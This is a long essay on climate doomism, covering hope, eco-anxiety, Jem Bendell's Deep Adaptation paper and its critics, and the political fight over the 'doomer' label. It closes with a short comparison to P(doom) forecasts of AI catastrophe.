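# Climate doomism, active hope and what they teach people who expect AI catastrophe

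## What doomism, hope and eco-anxiety mean

Climate doomism is the belief that people can no longer prevent or usefully limit catastrophic climate change, so action is pointless. Climate scientists and activists have argued about it for years. Some worry that grim forecasts lead people to give up. Others reply that the forecasts reflect the evidence, and that many of the scientists who make them have not given up. People who think artificial intelligence (AI) may cause a catastrophe are now having a similar argument.

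The word "doomer" predates either argument in its present form. In the 2000s it circulated on internet forums whose members expected world oil production to peak and industrial society to fail soon after. Some resigned themselves to this, while others altered their houses and wrote survival advice. By 2018 users of the message board 4chan had turned the doomer into a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had stopped trying. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in a *New Yorker* essay, "What If We Stopped Pretending?", that the world could not avert climate catastrophe, and commentary on the essay brought the word to general readers. The label has covered people who prepare and people who do nothing, so it is a poor guide to what anyone believes.

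### Three claims in one word

Doomism combines three claims that a person can accept or reject separately. The severity claim is that the harm will be very bad. Gretta Pecl of the University of Tasmania made such a claim when she predicted "major societal disruption within the next five years", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024).

The inevitability claim is that nobody can now avoid the harm. In October 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) made such a claim about one event. In its annual emissions report, it called the breach of the 2015 Paris Agreement's 1.5°C warming limit "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

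The futility claim is that nothing people do now makes a difference. In Ipsos' *People and Climate Change 2026* (2026), a poll in 31 countries, more than half of respondents disagreed with a version of this claim, that changing our behaviour is pointless because the climate will not respond.

Many writers accept severity but not the other two. In *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change*, the ethicist Nordgren (2021) compared eight positions from the climate debate. All eight were pessimistic about where warming leads if governments do little or nothing, but four were optimistic about mitigation, meaning efforts to limit the warming itself. The British economist Ann Pettifor holds one of those four positions. She considers climate change serious and urgent, but thinks governments still have time to deal with it by reforming the financial system that supports the fossil fuel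 industry, because they reformed that system once before, in the 1930s. Nordgren chose his texts to show the variety of views, so his count doesn't measure how common each view is. It does show that some informed people argue at length both that unchecked warming would be severe and that it can still be limited.

People can also believe that a catastrophe is inevitable without believing that action is futile. The philosopher Thom Brooks, another of Nordgren's eight, thinks a future environmental catastrophe is certain but doesn't consider our efforts pointless, since people can still influence how much the climate changes. UNEP makes a similar argument about the narrower matter of breaching 1.5°C, which it calls unavoidable, though it says countries can still limit how high warming peaks and how long it stays above that level. Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses governments' climate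 policies, likewise warns in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) against treating the coming breach as an excuse for defeatism.

Much confusion comes from not saying what it is too late for. Brian Heatley, who works at a British green think tank, thinks it is too late to hold warming to the Paris limits but still wants as much further mitigation as possible. Even Jem Bendell, whose Deep Adaptation agenda starts from the expectation of near-term social collapse, thinks people should keep trying to cut emissions, though he doubts they will succeed and puts adaptation first. Readers who take "too late" to mean that action is futile will often misread these writers.

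Nordgren gives two reasons why people who accept the same basic science reach such different conclusions. The first is that climate models are uncertain. The likely warming from each trillion tonnes of carbon ranges from 0.8 to 2.5°C, and the response of societies is even harder to model. The second is that political ideology shapes what people expect of the remedies. A writer who trusts markets and one who wants to replace them can look at the same record of slow progress and disagree about whether it will continue.

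### Hope, optimism, despair and anxiety

Optimism is the expectation that things will probably turn out well, and pessimism the expectation that they will not. To hope for an outcome is to want it and believe it possible, even if it is unlikely. A campaigner who gives a treaty one chance in ten can therefore hope for it without being optimistic about it. A person in despair still wants the outcome but no longer believes it possible. In ordinary speech, though, "despair" often means a passing mood, which a person can have without that settled belief. Henri Waisman, a researcher at a French policy institute, described such a mood to the *Guardian* in 2024, in remarks relayed by the news site Common Dreams. He said that he regularly had moments of despair, and that it helped then to remember how much had changed since 2005 and that every tenth of a degree matters.

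Constructive hope is hope based on what people can do rather than on playing down the problem. Active hope, a term from Joanna Macy and Chris Johnstone, is the practice of choosing an outcome and working towards it whatever its odds. In climate surveys, techno-optimism means the belief that technology will largely solve the problem.

Only a minority of Americans hold that last belief, even among those who take climate change seriously. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reported a March 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 US adults. Of those who thought climate change was doing the country at least some harm, 20% thought it extremely or very likely that new technology would address most of the resulting problems within 30 years. Half thought the same of major changes to everyday life.

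Some people with low expectations also get called techno-optimists. Jonathan Symons, an Australian political scientist whom Nordgren quotes, belongs to the ecomodernists, who look to advanced technology to solve climate change. He finds it puzzling that others call ecomodernists techno-optimists, because most of them think warming above 2°C is now inevitable and doubt that existing technologies are enough. But they believe a good outcome is still possible through the wise use of science. On the definitions above, that is closer to hope than to optimism.

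Eco-anxiety, or climate anxiety, is distress about environmental or climate change. The term covers everything from ordinary worry to trouble with sleep, work or study, and figures for one end are a poor guide to the other. Opinion polls mostly measure the mild end. In a YouGov poll of six European countries, which the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna summarised in *Istraživanje otkrilo paradoks* (November 2026), between 65% and 83% of respondents in each country said the climate crisis worried them, and between 23% and 42% were "very worried". The share who are very worried can change within months. In France it rose from 28% in April to 42% in August, and in Germany it rose from 27% to 40% and then fell to 31%. Being worried does not make someone a doomist, and even a person who loses sleep over a danger may do so because its outcome still seems open.

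### What scientists and the public expect

Climate experts have been pessimistic for some time. In 2024 Damian Carrington of the *Guardian* wrote to scientists who had been senior authors on reports since 2018 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. He had contact details for 843 of them, and 383 replied. Common Dreams reported that 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100, nearly half expected 3°C or more, and only 6% thought warming would stay within 1.5°C. Many described themselves as hopeless, infuriated or scared. Because more than half did not reply, the results may overrepresent the most distressed.

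A second survey from the same year makes this unlikely to explain much of the result. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 211 IPCC authors, about 23% of those invited. Their median estimate of peak warming this century was 2.7°C. About 86% expected more than 2°C, and 58% saw at least an even chance of reaching 3°C. Reweighting the sample to match the IPCC's authors by gender, continent and field barely changed the averages, although it could not correct for differences in mood.

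The same respondents were more optimistic about emissions than about temperature. Two thirds expected the world to reach net zero carbon dioxide, the point at which removals balance emissions, before 2085. In the IPCC's scenarios, reaching net zero by then goes with warming of less than 2°C, which means many respondents gave emissions and temperature forecasts that do not fit together. Wynes and colleagues could not tell whether respondents distrusted the scenarios, misjudged how the climate responds to emissions, or read the questions differently. They also found that respondents tended to assume their colleagues shared their views, so those with the highest or lowest expectations wrongly placed themselves near the average. A scientist's account of what the profession privately believes therefore deserves some caution, whether it is optimistic or pessimistic.

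Projections from late 2026 are close to what these scientists expected. UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026); the headline's 2.6°C assumes that countries keep their pledges. Climate Action Tracker projects 2.7°C under current policies and 1.9°C if governments meet every target they have announced, including the long-term ones. The difference depends on what governments do, so a temperature forecast for 2100 includes a forecast of human effort. When the *Guardian* published its results, the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe said that how hot the century gets depends largely on people's decisions, which climate scientists are not experts in.

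Many Americans have become gloomier about that human part. Kennedy and Pula asked how likely it was that countries around the world, including the United States, would together do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change. Among Democrats, 69% said this would definitely or probably not happen, up from 51% in 2022. About six in ten of all adults said the same, and a quarter expected enough action. During this period the Trump administration left international climate agreements and weakened limits on power plant emissions, so the rise may reflect news of these decisions more than a change of mind about the climate.

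People who expect others to do too little may still think those others could make a difference. In the same survey, 80% of the Democrats who saw at least some harm from climate change said that the federal government could do a lot to reduce its effects. Respondents of both parties had much less faith in what ordinary people could do. Psychologists use the term "collective efficacy" for the belief that a group can bring about the change it wants by acting together. These answers suggest that this belief depends heavily on which group people are asked about.

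In each of the six countries YouGov polled in November 2026 (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain), between 11% and 24% of people said it was too late to avoid the worst consequences of the climate crisis, Federalna reported. Between 45% and 63% thought there was still time if the approach changed drastically. YouGov's *Ahead of COP31, where do Europeans stand on climate change?* led with that finding. No more than a fifth in any country thought present measures would be enough. An earlier YouGov survey of Western Europeans found 14% to 19% choosing "too late" in most of the countries it covered, so the two polls give no clear sign of a surge.

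These figures probably overstate doomism in the strict sense. Someone who believes the worst effects are now unavoidable may still think that less severe ones are worth preventing. Ipsos asked separately whether it was already too late and whether acting was pointless. Half of the people surveyed across 31 countries rejected the idea that it was too late. The other half did not all accept it, since respondents could also decline to take a side.

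### P(doom)

People who worry about AI often express their forecast as P(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In September 2026, during a surge of public alarm about AI, Evan Hubinger gave a personal estimate of extinction risk above 10% within a decade. Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety (September 2026) reported his estimate in "AISN #81", along with his judgement that current models pose little risk. Some other researchers put the probability well below 1%, and others put it above 90%. The estimates differ partly because people count different outcomes as doom, look ahead over different periods, and make different assumptions about how hard anyone will try to prevent it.

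A p(doom) of 10%, or even 60%, is a claim about severity with a probability attached. The catastrophe may still not happen, and the estimate implies nothing about whether effort can change the odds. Yet people in AI debates call those with high estimates "doomers", including some who spend their careers trying to reduce the risk.

Climate and AI forecasts also differ in the kind of harm they predict. Climate scientists predict an amount of warming, and much of the damage is graded harm, which grows as warming increases, so every reduction helps. Human extinction is a threshold harm, which happens in full or not at all. Waisman could steady himself with the thought that every tenth of a degree matters, but a person who fears extinction from AI has no obvious equivalent. That person might find another reason to go on, or might respond to fear, hope and the company of others much as climate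 activists do. How do forecasts affect people's effort, and do AI forecasts affect it in the same way?

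## The claim that collapse is inevitable: Deep Adaptation and its critics

Jem Bendell made the best documented case that it is too late to save industrial society from climate change. In July 2018, while a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria in England, he released "Deep Adaptation", a paper concluding that climate change had made near-term social collapse inevitable. People downloaded it more than half a million times within about a year, and it influenced Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that began in Britain in 2018 and uses civil disobedience to press governments to cut emissions.

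Bendell inferred runaway warming from climate measurements, and the collapse of society from runaway warming. His critics examined his argument almost line by line and he replied the same way, so readers can see fairly precisely where it fails.

### The 2018 paper

According to IFLAS's *New Paper on Deep Adaptation to Climate Chaos* (2018), an announcement by Bendell's university institute, he studied some climate science at Cambridge in the 1990s and then relied on the IPCC's assessments for decades. When he returned to the research, he concluded that the IPCC worked too slowly and had underestimated the pace of change. He then concentrated on data from 2014 onwards from journals, research institutes and websites.

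Much of the evidence in Bendell's *Deep Adaptation* (2018) was uncontroversial. Seventeen of the 18 warmest years on record had come since 2001, and the Arctic had lost over two thirds of its September sea ice. The more contested evidence concerned feedbacks, in which warming causes a change that causes further warming. Melting sea ice, for example, exposes dark water, which absorbs sunlight that the ice would have reflected. Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge specialist in polar oceans, expected an ice-free Arctic summer within a few years and thought the loss of ice would add 50% to the warming from human carbon dioxide. Bendell wrote that this alone made the IPCC's calculations redundant.

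The other feedback was the release of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas frozen in Arctic soils and under the sea floor. In 2010 a group of scientists warned that a large release from the sea floor could heat the atmosphere by more than 5°C within a few years. Bendell reported that a 2017 review had found no evidence for a sudden release on that scale, but he thought the review inconclusive, partly because few instruments measure methane over the Arctic Ocean. He cited readings from the website Arctic News that showed methane rising faster at middle altitudes than at ground level, which he argued was consistent with methane coming from the sea.

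He described recent changes in ice, sea level and methane as non-linear, meaning they did not proceed at a steady rate. From this he inferred runaway climate change, in which warming no longer depends on how much people emit. He also saw little chance of a rescue, because emissions were still rising and Wadhams had calculated that machines that remove carbon from the air would have to be scaled up two-million-fold within two years.

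Bendell predicted that uncontrollable warming would bring starvation, migration, disease and war into his readers' own lives. He expected climate stress to disrupt the basic functioning of societies, including rich ones, in less than ten years. He summed up his view as "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction", and acknowledged that he had chosen to interpret the information this way.

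Bendell also tried to explain why his colleagues had not reached the same conclusion. Scientists are cautious by habit, he argued, and environmental professionals need to believe in progress to feel that their work has value. No charity, company or political party gains by announcing a collapse. These pressures are real and might keep people quiet about a coming collapse, but they are not evidence for one, because people can also have motives for avoiding a conclusion that is false.

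Bendell submitted the paper to the *Sustainability Accounting, Management and Policy Journal*. One reviewer wanted him to build on existing research and thought some of his language was unsuitable for a scholarly article. The other objected that he called collapse inevitable "as if that was a factual statement", and worried that readers would feel helpless and disengage. Bendell replied that management scholars had published nothing on collapse for him to build on, and that researchers should not censor a conclusion because it might upset people.

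Bendell's accounts of the decision on his paper differ. In 2018 he wrote that the reviewers had rejected it and required major revisions. In *Staying Curious During Collapse* (Bendell, 2024), he denied that they had asked for "major revisions" and said the editor had withheld the reviewers' decisions and invited him to resubmit. In both accounts he refused to change his conclusion and released the paper through his institute.

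Bendell's Deep Adaptation agenda began as three questions. The first, resilience, is how people can keep what they most want to keep. The second, relinquishment, is what they should give up to avoid making matters worse, such as homes on vulnerable coasts. The third, restoration, is what they can bring back from earlier ways of living, such as seasonal diets. Bendell later added a fourth, reconciliation, which is what and whom people should make peace with as they face their mortality. He gave up his own research on corporate sustainability and worked on local currencies and community development.

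### Where the argument fails

The most detailed critique was *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt, 2020), published on the website openDemocracy. Thomas Nicholas was a doctoral student in plasma physics, Galen Hall researched climate policy and Colleen Schmidt had recently graduated in plant ecology. They wrote as members of Extinction Rebellion and other climate movements, and several climate scientists checked their claims. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt agreed with Bendell that some form of collapse was plausible if governments failed to act, but disputed that it was inevitable. In response, Bendell annotated their essay and, within two weeks, released a second edition of his paper.

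The critics showed that Bendell had misapplied Wadhams's figure for Arctic ice. An extra 50% would amount to about 0.4°C and would require the Arctic to be ice-free all year. Losing only the summer ice would add 0.15 to 0.2°C, and about half of that had already happened. Wadhams had also wrongly predicted ice-free summers by 2018. Bendell admitted and corrected the mistake about year-round ice, but he still maintained that one ice-free summer would lead to others until the ice was gone in every season. Even then, losing the ice would add a few tenths of a degree, which is serious but far from runaway warming.

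The methane argument was weaker still. Nicholas and colleagues cited several reviews whose authors thought a catastrophic release from the sea floor was unlikely this century, partly because microbes consume much of the gas before it reaches the air. Arctic soils and sea-floor deposits gave off roughly 2 to 10 million tons of methane a year, compared with about 100 million from fossil fuels, so people controlled the larger source. The critics also pointed out that Arctic News had once extended a curve through temperature data to forecast 20°C of warming by 2040.

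Bendell answered that he had used the site only for its measurements and had never said that the release had begun. But he accepted that the measurements were alarming without being conclusive, and replaced them with published studies. The critics also wrongly accused him of ignoring papers that disagreed with him, although he had reported the main finding of the 2017 review before questioning it. His real error was to treat the danger as certain when the shortage of measurements meant, at most, that it could not be ruled out.

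The critics then argued that non-linear change is not necessarily unstoppable. Covid-19 spread non-linearly, and some countries still brought it under control. A child's growth is also non-linear, and anyone who extended the curve from infancy would expect an 80-year-old to be 100 feet tall. Climate models already include many feedbacks, and a review of 15 models used since 1970 found that they had not systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. Bendell called the distinction between non-linear and unstoppable change reasonable but irrelevant, because processes as massive as melting ice sheets may be beyond human control. His point is fair for some ice sheets, but it does not show that global temperature is also beyond human control.

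Bendell's best reply concerned tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change in the climate system sustains itself. Nicholas and colleagues had argued that a cascade of them would probably not start below 2°C and would take centuries or longer to unfold. Bendell pointed to a 2019 article in *Nature* by Timothy Lenton and other specialists, who saw signs of activity in nine tipping points and thought the world "might" already have crossed the threshold for a cascade. This supports his claim that the danger is severe and possibly close. But Lenton and his colleagues did not say a cascade had begun, and they thought people could still influence how fast the damage built up.

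The argument for inevitability fails most clearly at the step from a damaged climate to a collapsed society. Nicholas and colleagues complained that Bendell had neither defined collapse nor explained how it would happen. He conceded both points and said he had been new to the subject, but objected that his conclusion had never depended only on ice and methane. That objection is hard to reconcile with his 2018 letter to the journal's editor, in which he called the summary of climate science the core of the paper and wrote that "everything then flows from the conclusion of that analysis".

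In the second edition, Bendell defined collapse as an uneven ending of people's normal ways of getting food, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning. He wrote that the paper "does not prove the inevitability of such collapse". Inevitability was now his personal conclusion, based on an overview of social, economic and political factors that he had not yet published, so readers could not check the basis for it.

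In the second edition, Bendell also cited a 2017 paper by two climate scientists as giving humanity a 20% chance of extinction this century, but in his annotations he gave the paper's figure as 1 in 20, or 5%.

Some of the criticism was unfair to Bendell. Nicholas and colleagues wrote as though he took seriously a scenario in which failing societies lead to nuclear meltdowns and human extinction. He had attributed it to the retired ecologist Guy McPherson while surveying other people's views, and had reached a different conclusion himself. openDemocracy added a clarification in 2022. Bendell also complained that his critics were not climate scientists, though neither was he, and that Nicholas was affiliated with the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Readers may want to know about that affiliation, but it is irrelevant to how much warming the loss of sea ice would cause.

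### Did Bendell think action was pointless?

Nicholas and colleagues quoted Bendell as claiming that "there is no 'effective' response" to the crisis. Bendell called the quote fake, but the words come from his letter to the journal's editor, which he appended to the 2018 paper. He was correcting a reviewer who had described deep adaptation as an effective response to climate change.

Yet in the same paper, Bendell wrote that cutting emissions and removing carbon from the air were "more critical than ever", because nobody can fully know where the point of no return lies until the world has passed it. So he did not claim that effort makes no difference. His reason also undermines his main conclusion, since someone who cannot tell whether the world has passed that point has little basis for calling collapse inevitable.

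The movement around the paper could still give people the impression that cutting emissions no longer mattered. Its Facebook group discouraged discussion of mitigation. Bendell defended the rule by saying that the group existed to help people decide how to live with the expectation of collapse, and that groups working on mitigation also keep to their subject. That is reasonable for a single group, but a newcomer who read nothing else would learn little about mitigation, which Bendell himself considered critical.

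Bendell and his critics also disagreed about what follows if collapse is coming. Nicholas and colleagues argued that mass civil disobedience would then make no sense, because the governments it targeted would soon fall apart. The climate scientist Michael Mann has gone further, charging that doomism serves polluters. Bendell replied that many people who expect collapse do join protests, and that a movement could press governments to secure food supplies or make nuclear sites safe. The argument against civil disobedience works only if the sole purpose of protest is to prevent collapse entirely. Nicholas and colleagues had themselves written that collapse comes in degrees and that people should keep trying to limit the damage at every stage, which is a reason to act even if some collapse is certain.

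### Accepting collapse and carrying on

Deep Adaptation kept its following after Bendell stopped claiming to have proved that collapse is inevitable, possibly because its appeal never depended mainly on the proof. A scholar of religion argued in *Deep Adaptation & Its Critics* (2020) that Deep Adaptation is a spiritual movement, and that people who attack or defend it on empirical grounds may lose sight of the impulse behind it.

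Other people had accepted the end of industrial civilisation earlier. In 2009 the English writers Paul Kingsnorth and Dougald Hine founded the Dark Mountain Project, a network of writers and artists, with a manifesto called *Uncivilisation*. Kingsnorth, a former environmental campaigner, no longer believed that campaigning could save the civilisation he lived in. In a later essay, "Dark Ecology", he listed things he still thought worth doing. The first was to withdraw from the fight. Others included protecting wild species, doing practical work with one's hands and building refuges where skills and knowledge might survive. Hine was among those who encouraged Bendell to write *Deep Adaptation*, although he later criticised the paper in a book.

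The American pastor and writer Michael Dowd began using the term "post-doom" in 2019. He believed that climate change would inevitably bring down civilisation, and asked whether despair had to be the last stage of accepting this. Before he died in 2023, he recorded more than fifty conversations with people who had been through that despair. One of his published definitions was "Living meaningfully, compassionately, and courageously, no matter what." In practice this meant being grateful, helping neighbours, and grieving in groups.

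These examples show that people can believe in inevitable collapse without becoming idle. They are weaker evidence on whether such people keep trying to limit warming, since much of what Kingsnorth and Dowd recommended would be worth doing whatever happened to emissions. The political scientist Joost de Moor has found that such stories are increasingly common in climate movements but often have little influence on strategy. This evidence also comes from people who found a way to carry on, and those who accepted collapse and gave up are less likely to start a network or record an interview about it.

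### What scientists now expect

Bendell argued in 2024 that newer data showed analyses like his had been closer to reality than the mainstream climate science of 2018. He has a case on the speed of warming. In 2020 he cited researchers who expected the world to pass 1.5°C by about 2030. The IPCC had earlier put the chance of this at only 17%. UNEP now considers that breach unavoidable.

His most alarming temperature figure has held up much less well. The second edition cited models in which current emissions led to more than 6°C of warming by the end of the century. UNEP's projection of 2.8°C under current policies is less than half that.

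Tipping points have become a more pressing concern since the dispute. In the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, Lenton and about 160 other researchers concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing theirs. This is a disaster for reefs and for the people who depend on them for food and income, but dying reefs add little to warming, so it doesn't mean that warming is running away. Nicholas and colleagues had already distinguished in 2020 between tipping points that damage a particular ecosystem and those that cause substantial further warming.

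Some researchers now discuss social collapse openly. *Planetary Solvency* (2025), by Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and scientists at the University of Exeter, warned that climate shocks could halve the world's economic output between 2070 and 2090 if governments did not act. It also warned that states could fail and billions of people could die if warming reached 3°C by 2050. Actuaries study bad outcomes so that people can avoid them, and these warnings depend on conditions that may not occur. Warming of 3°C by 2050 would be far faster than UNEP projects under current policies.

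Serious researchers are trying to estimate the risk of collapse, and Bendell was right that his profession had neglected it. But neither UNEP nor the specialists on tipping points describe collapse as inevitable, and how far the world warms still depends partly on what governments do.

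## The political dispute over calling people doomers

Bendell's critics mostly disputed his science. The climate scientist Michael Mann makes a political accusation, that doomism helps polluters whether or not doomers mean it to. Several writers have replied that attacks on doomers protect other powerful interests. Both accusations depend partly on who spreads despair, how many people share it and what they then do.

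### The charge that despair does the work of denial

Mann devoted a chapter of *The New Climate War* (2021) to doomism. He argues that despair now helps polluters the way denial used to. Voters who think nothing can be done demand no more of a government than voters who think nothing is wrong. In Inside Climate News' *‘Doomism’ or Reality?* (2022), Mann said that fossil fuel interests had "weaponized doomism" because they wanted climate advocates "on the sidelines, not the frontlines". The climate policy expert Ketan Joshi has called doomism "the new denialism", as Szumer reported in *Existential therapy for the end of civilisation* (2021).

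A 2023 article in The New Republic called doomerism worse than denial, on the grounds that deniers would never have acted on climate change anyway. This assumes that doomers would otherwise have helped. The movement would lose no support if someone who would have opposed climate policy anyway became a doomer.

Mann developed the charge with Peter Hotez, a specialist in tropical medicine, in their book *Science Under Siege* (2025). An excerpt, *Action on climate change faces new threat*, argues that doomism helps polluters in two ways, by convincing would-be advocates that their cause is hopeless and by turning activists against scientists. It also describes a stream of abuse on Twitter, now X. Eliot Jacobson, a self-described doomer with about 75,000 followers there, called Mann and the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe "hopium addicts".

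"Hopium", from "hope" and "opium", means comforting hope that people take like a drug. Mann and Hotez treat the word as a smear, but people who want more climate action use it too. The climate writer Mary Heglar applies it to passive hope, which lets people leave the work to others. James Hansen, whose early predictions of warming proved accurate, titled a 2024 newsletter "Hope vs Hopium".

Mann and Hotez accuse Hansen of "soft doomism", their term for the view that emissions cuts alone cannot prevent catastrophic warming. Hansen had written that the United Nations was lying about the 1.5°C and 2°C targets, which it knew were dead. Mann and Hotez reply that he confuses pessimism about governments with a finding about physics. They also object that he uses this pessimism to argue for geoengineering, such as spraying reflective chemicals into the upper atmosphere, which could have dangerous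 side effects and give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

They are right that a target can be physically possible but politically out of reach. But they also wrote that rapid cuts this decade could still keep warming below 1.5°C, and about a year later UNEP called the breach unavoidable. Hansen's claim about 2°C is unresolved, since on Climate Action Tracker's figures governments could still meet that target by keeping all their promises. Whatever the merits of geoengineering, Hansen wants governments to do more, so a label that puts him close to people who have given up is misleading.

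Diana Stuart, a professor at Northern Arizona University, has concentrated on how to answer doomists. Her article *I have no future* (2025) proposes four messages:

- Doomism misunderstands the science.
- Limiting warming can still save a great deal.
- More people support climate action than most of us realise.
- Climate change could prompt a transition to a fairer system that also improves wellbeing.

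The first two messages directly answer the claims of inevitability and futility, and current projections support both messages. The third has some evidence behind it. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, reports that 64% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming in November 2025. When the researchers asked people to guess that share, 61% guessed too low and only 8% were about right. People who underestimate how many others are worried may well also underestimate how many support a policy, though worry and support are different. The fourth message is a political hope, which a reader can reject without misunderstanding any science.

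In *Rejecting Climate Doomism*, Stuart (2026) recommends specific policies and bases her case for action on active hope. She acknowledges that some of the policies face many obstacles but argues that they are still possible and worth pursuing, so she is not asking despairing readers to become confident.

### The countercharge

In *Hope vs Hopium*, Nick Gottlieb of Simon Fraser University in Canada asks who benefits from dividing people into the hopeful and the doomed. He argues that the emphasis on hope leads communicators to follow alarming research with assurances that the switch to clean energy is inevitable, although governments could easily undo the progress so far. He says it also leads scientists and reporters to soften their language for fear of scaring the public. He thinks this paternalism helps the far right present climate policy as something experts impose on everyone else, and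 that calling people doomers mainly shuts out those who doubt that capitalism can solve the problem.

That may be true of some accusers, but others want radical change. Stuart calls for far-reaching social and economic reform. Charlie Heller, who told The New Republic that "Doomism is the worst," belongs to an ecosocialist group that helped pass a public renewable energy law in New York. A wish to defend the existing order therefore can't fully explain the charge.

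Bendell uses "brightsiding", a term he took from the climate writer David Spratt, to mean putting a positive gloss on a bad situation. In *The biggest mistakes in climate communications, part 2*, he criticises the consultancy Futerra, which surveyed 20,000 people in 27 countries with Ipsos. Futerra called people "fatalists" if they thought humanity could not reduce climate change, and "defeatists" if they thought it could but would not. Bendell objects that the "defeatists" may simply be realistic.

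His objection is sound, because someone can expect governments to fail and still want them to try. In Pew's March 2026 survey, 69% of Democrats expected countries to do too little about climate change and 87% supported more US climate policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). At least half of Democrats must therefore have held both views.

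Futerra's founder, Townsend (2022), reported "deeply worrying levels of fatalism" among young people, a fifth of whom said it was too late to "fix" climate change. The word "fix" is ambiguous too. A respondent might have meant that nobody can restore the climate of 1850, which is true for any practical purpose and compatible with wanting deep cuts in emissions.

Careless use of the label has led to unfair accounts of particular people. After Bendell complained about Mazza's *Coming Back from Climate Doomism*, an essay against doomism, the Australian magazine Kill Your Darlings added an editor's note. In it, the magazine acknowledged that the essay sometimes misrepresented him and wrongly implied that he did not use scientific literature.

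The German journalist Theresa Leisgang and the futures researcher Gerriet Schwen made a similar complaint in *Climate communication is irrationally hopeful* (September 2026). They recall that in February 2024 the EU's climate service confirmed the first 12 consecutive months above 1.5°C, and that no public debate followed, although activists and business leaders had spent years promising to keep that target alive. They blame the belief that anyone who is not optimistic must be discouraging. They think this belief underestimates people, who often help one another after disasters.

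Their own account of the science is too bleak, however. They write that the world is in the worst-case scenario climate scientists have modelled, but UNEP expects far less warming than that under current policies. They also treat collapse as inevitable, yet do not conclude that effort is futile. They want people to count small successes, including every fraction of a degree of warming prevented.

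Wen Stephenson, an American journalist and climate activist, defends despair more directly. In an interview with Drilled, a climate news outlet, about his book *Learning to Live in the Dark*, he called despair warranted and even rational "on some level", but also dangerous, and defeating for anyone in a political movement. He recommends working through it, preferably with other people, until it leaves room for resolve, which he finds sturdier than hope. So Stephenson and Mann agree that despair can ruin a movement, but Stephenson doubts that reassurance prevents it. He also calls it "a form of denial" to pretend that anything short of revolutionary political change will be enough.

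In *Eco-Miserabilism and Radical Hope*, the political theorist Thaler (2023) defends writers who go further than Stephenson, such as Roy Scranton, who wrote that "this civilization is already dead". Thaler argues that these writers still hope something good will emerge, though they refuse to describe it. He admits that this interpretation contradicts some of what they say, so it is better evidence that pessimism can leave room for hope than that Scranton is hopeful.

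### Bill Gates and the "doomsday view"

On October 28, 2025, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil, Bill Gates published *Three tough truths about climate*, a memo against what he called a "doomsday view" of climate change. He described this view as the belief that warming will "decimate civilization" within a few decades and that nothing matters more than limiting it. Gates (2025) replied that people would be able to live and thrive in most places, and that temperatures in 2100 would probably be 2 to 3°C above those of 1850. He noted that the International Energy Agency had cut its forecast of carbon dioxide emissions in 2040 from 50 billion tons a year to 30 billion. He wanted governments to give more weight to health and farming in poor countries, though he called every tenth of a degree of prevented warming "hugely beneficial".

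Gates attacked a claim about how severe climate change will be and the priorities that some people draw from it. The people Mann calls doomers think nothing can be done, while those Gates criticised think cutting emissions matters more than anything else. The two groups hold nearly opposite views on whether effort is worthwhile, although both expect a frightening future.

Donald Trump announced the next day that he had won "the War on the Climate Change Hoax" (AFP, *Trump declares victory against climate 'hoax' after Bill Gates comments*, 2025). Gates called this "a gigantic misreading" (Musto, *Bill Gates hits back at Trump after climate memo response*). The *Wall Street Journal* welcomed the memo as a sign that the "climate conformity caucus" was breaking up. Mike Hulme, a geographer who has long argued against alarm about the climate, also welcomed it. He wrote "I fully agree", then restated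 Gates's points more strongly, calling temperature control "a poor policy target" (*‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’*, 2025).

Several climate scientists accused Gates of attacking a straw man in his memo against doomsday thinking and of inventing a choice between cutting emissions and helping the poor, as Noor reported in *Scientists criticize 'straw man' arguments in Bill Gates climate memo* (2025). Mann, who was among the memo's harshest critics, complained in *Michael Mann to Bill Gates* (2025) that people whose only tool is technology see a technological fix for every problem. His attack on the memo is consistent with his criticism of doomism, because he opposes both people who say the harm is beyond control and people he believes are playing it down.

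The label then spread to Mann's colleague Joe Romm, who had written that warming could well "decimate civilization" and that Gates's proposals would make this more likely. Bradley (2025), in *Joe Romm*, a post on a free-market energy blog, accused him of "doomism" for saying so. Romm was arguing for faster emissions cuts, so by Bradley's standard anyone who gives a serious warning is a doomer.

### Do fossil fuel interests spread doomism?

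Mann and Hotez write that polluters and oil states are "fanning" doomism and that bots and trolls have deliberately widened the split among activists. Their excerpt quotes hostile tweets but cites no company memo, payment or identified bot network. The tweets show only that some doomers are abusive. Fossil fuel companies would benefit if climate advocates lost heart, but that alone does not show that they are causing it. The claim may still be true, but it needs better evidence.

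There is more evidence for a related tactic, attacking climate solutions. John Cook, who studies climate misinformation at Monash University in Australia, says that opponents of climate policy have shifted to this from denying the science. *Too late to save the planet?* (Broom, 2023) quotes him to support the claim that "it's too late" has become the leading myth among climate sceptics, but his remarks are about misinformation on solutions. Someone who says that wind farms don't work may think there is no climate problem, rather than that it is too late to solve it.

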